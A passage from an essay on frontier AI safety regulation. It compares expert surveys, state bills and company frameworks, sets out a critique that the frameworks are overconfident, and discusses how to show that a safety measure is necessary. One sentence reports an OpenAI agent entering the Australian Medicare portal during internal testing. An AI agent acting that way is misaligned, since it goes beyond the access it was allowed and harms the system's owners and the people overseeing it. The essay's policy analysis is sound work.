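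The average rating was 1.39. Assessing risks before release and testing for dangerous capabilities rated highest, at 1.9, followed by outside audits of models, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), all at 1.8. The lowest ratings, though still above zero, went to notifying other AI companies before releasing a powerful model (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting companies scrutinise each other (0.7).

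Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked a more relevant question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They had 76 experts judge whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four large-scale risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts could also say that a measure was not technically feasible. Each range in the table runs from the level of agreement for the risk with the least agreement to the level for the risk with the most.

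| Measure | Schuett and colleagues (average, −2 to 2) | Uuk and colleagues (experts who agreed it would work) | Frontier documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86% | In all nine of CSIS's texts |
| Outside audit of models | 1.8 | 62–87% | Required in Illinois and, with exceptions, by the Code; optional in California and New York |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% | Clearly required in six of the nine |
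| Halting when a model is too dangerous | 1.6 | 51–78%, if a third party sets the limit | In eleven of twelve company policies; no general duty in California or New York |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 | 59–79%, for a group of similar structures | Required by the Code; not in California or New York |

The surveyed experts favored risk assessment, and the documents include it too. This is the best support the surveys give to the argument from overlap, because the experts endorsed the measure before legislators adopted it. The experts supported outside audits almost as strongly, but two of the three state laws leave them optional.

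However, neither survey is fully independent of the documents. Schuett and colleagues based some of their survey statements on what AI companies were already doing or planning, and hoped their results would influence standards and laws. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys, and Bommasani co-wrote both the second survey and the study of the White House pledges. SaferAI's criteria include many practices that scored well in the first survey.

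Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording also raised the level of support, since somebody who favours "audits" may dislike every specific proposal for one. A majority endorsed 49 of the 50 statements, and it is hard to believe that all 49 practices are indispensable. The experts agreed that companies should adopt these practices, which does not mean they thought safety would fail without them.

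Uuk and colleagues asked about effectiveness, which is an improvement, but they told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. A measure rated effective under those conditions can still do little if a company writes its own version and nobody checks it. Only about six of the 76 respondents came from industry, so the survey is also a poor guide to what developers would find difficult.

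A larger, more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts about risks rather than remedies. They considered 24 categories of risk over three rounds in late 2025, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. The results can help decide which harms deserve attention, but experts can agree that a risk is serious without agreeing on what would reduce it.

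### When opposition removes a measure

Overlap alone does not show which measures are necessary, because a measure missing from most documents may still be necessary. Outside testing had overwhelming support in both surveys, but legislators in California and New York removed it from their bills amid resistance from industry.

CSIS thinks states have not forbidden developers to release models that are too dangerous probably because of the same pressure and a concern that such rules are too prescriptive. It suggests that pushback from companies may also be why many documents do not require a named senior manager to answer for safety. Overlap increases partly because bills tend to lose their most disputed provisions as they move through a legislature. If nine bills each began with ten measures and lost everything that a large company opposed, the remaining measures would be almost identical,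 and the overlap would mostly show what companies were willing to accept.

A deleted measure was not necessarily a good one. Companies sometimes object because a rule is badly designed, and SB 1047's shutdown requirement could itself have caused harm. New York's removal of whistleblower protections from its bill is harder to defend on those grounds, since CSIS calls such protections highly effective and cheap. A deletion shows that somebody objected, but readers have to examine the objection to judge whether it was sound.

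### The objection that the frameworks are overconfident

All the documents could also be wrong in the same way. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the leading companies' policies share a basic flaw: they list dangers the company can foresee and treat everything else as safe. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for warning about superintelligent AI, but do not speak for all of it. They reviewed five policies in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025.

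Part of their complaint is that the policies tend to treat test results as an upper bound on what a model can do. The results are a lower bound, because a test that fails to find a dangerous ability shows only that the testers did not bring it out. For instance, Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose" severe risks. The critics would insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the safeguards apply only to models that the company has correctly identified.

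The critics want companies to estimate how likely they are to miss a danger altogether, to fail to detect it in a particular model, or to lack adequate safeguards once they have found it. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If these failures are independent and have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, then

chance that a danger gets through = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

If each probability were 10%, the chance would be about 27%. A company that looked only at its safeguards would estimate it at 10%. These numbers are invented, but none of the five policies provides for estimating the real ones. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

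The critics accept that such numbers would be guesses, especially for biological attacks, but say that companies should publish them with their uncertainty so that other people can challenge them. That seems right, provided nobody mistakes the guesses for measurements. A company that had to write "between 1% and 40%" instead of "acceptable" would at least reveal how little it knew.

Collman and colleagues' criticism of the policies does not depend on their belief that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, a belief many readers will not share. SaferAI, using a different method and later versions of the policies, also found that no policy commits its company to a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release, and that every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept.

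Shared omissions are a serious problem for the argument from overlap. If twelve policies all left out the same necessary measure, they would still appear to agree, and counting the measures they share could not reveal the omission.

### Minimum rules as a floor

Supporters of shared minimum rules can accept nearly all of this. They can argue that a developer that does not even assess its models should not be building them, and that minimum rules prevent the least careful company from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work. Neither argument requires claiming that risk assessments and published frameworks make frontier AI safe.

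A legal minimum that requires every large developer to publish a framework also lets researchers compare the wording, as SaferAI did, and lets legislators see which promises are empty. Most of the texts that CSIS compared require regular reviews, so companies can correct some mistakes without waiting for a new law. And a company cannot drop a legal minimum when competition gets harder. CSIS points out that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, no authority could have compelled it to do so, and another company might have released the model.

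People may treat a minimum standard as the most a company needs to do. A company that meets every legal requirement can tell customers and investors that it is safe, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Collman and colleagues read OpenAI's 2023 framework as a limit on the company's caution, with the message "This is the most cautious you can expect us to be." Other bills have also moved towards SB 53, which is what one would expect if the first minimum had become the standard. But Illinois required outside audits after California had declined to, so a low minimum in one state doesn't stop another from doing more. The defence of a minimum is sound as long as its supporters describe it as only a minimum.

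### What evidence of necessity would look like

A measure is necessary only if risk becomes unacceptable without it and nothing else could take its place. Accident investigations, trials and the experience of other industries could help show this, but counting the documents that include the measure cannot.

An accident investigator asks whether the harm would still have happened if a particular measure had been in place. OpenAI already had a published framework when its agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, so having one was not enough to prevent the breach. The breach makes a better case for watching models closely during internal tests. One accident seldom shows that a measure is necessary, however, because other developers may have lacked the same measure without any trouble. Investigators also need to study near misses and cases in which a safeguard worked. Collman and colleagues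 describe oil industry procedures in which investigators use both accidents and near misses to turn unexpected risks into documented ones with a plan or a manager's explicit approval.

Trials are more informative for technical safeguards, because researchers can switch them off one at a time. Suppose that a team sends the same harmful requests to four versions of a model and gets these invented results:

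| Safeguards in use | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Refusal training only | 20% |
| Filter only | 8% |
| Refusal training and filter | 2% |

If the acceptable limit is 5%, both safeguards are necessary, at least among the options tested, but at 10% the filter alone is enough. Whether a safeguard is necessary therefore depends on how much risk people will accept. Companies rarely define that level in terms outsiders can check, so nobody can yet say which of their safeguards are necessary, even with perfect test data.

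Human uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, are among the most useful trials because they show whether the model poses a danger that safeguards need to prevent. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run these trials on the flagship models in its Index.

Legal duties are much harder to test. Researchers could compare developers before and after New York's law takes effect, or states with and without mandatory audits. But the same few companies are subject to several of these laws, and they are changing their models and policies for many other reasons. If reported incidents rose in 2027, the cause might be more dangerous models or better reporting.

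The absence of a measure from every framework is weak evidence that it is unnecessary. Even industries with decades more experience than AI have gone without important safety measures for long periods. Manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, so a comparison of car designs from that period would have found it in none of them.

Experience from other industries is most useful where failures have the same cause. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators use internal auditors and risk officers partly because managers under commercial pressure may overrule people worried about safety. AI companies face that pressure too, yet seven of the twelve policies in SaferAI's study score zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could simply adopt such practices from other industries, whereas good methods for measuring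 the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet. A nuclear operator can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, but AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models.
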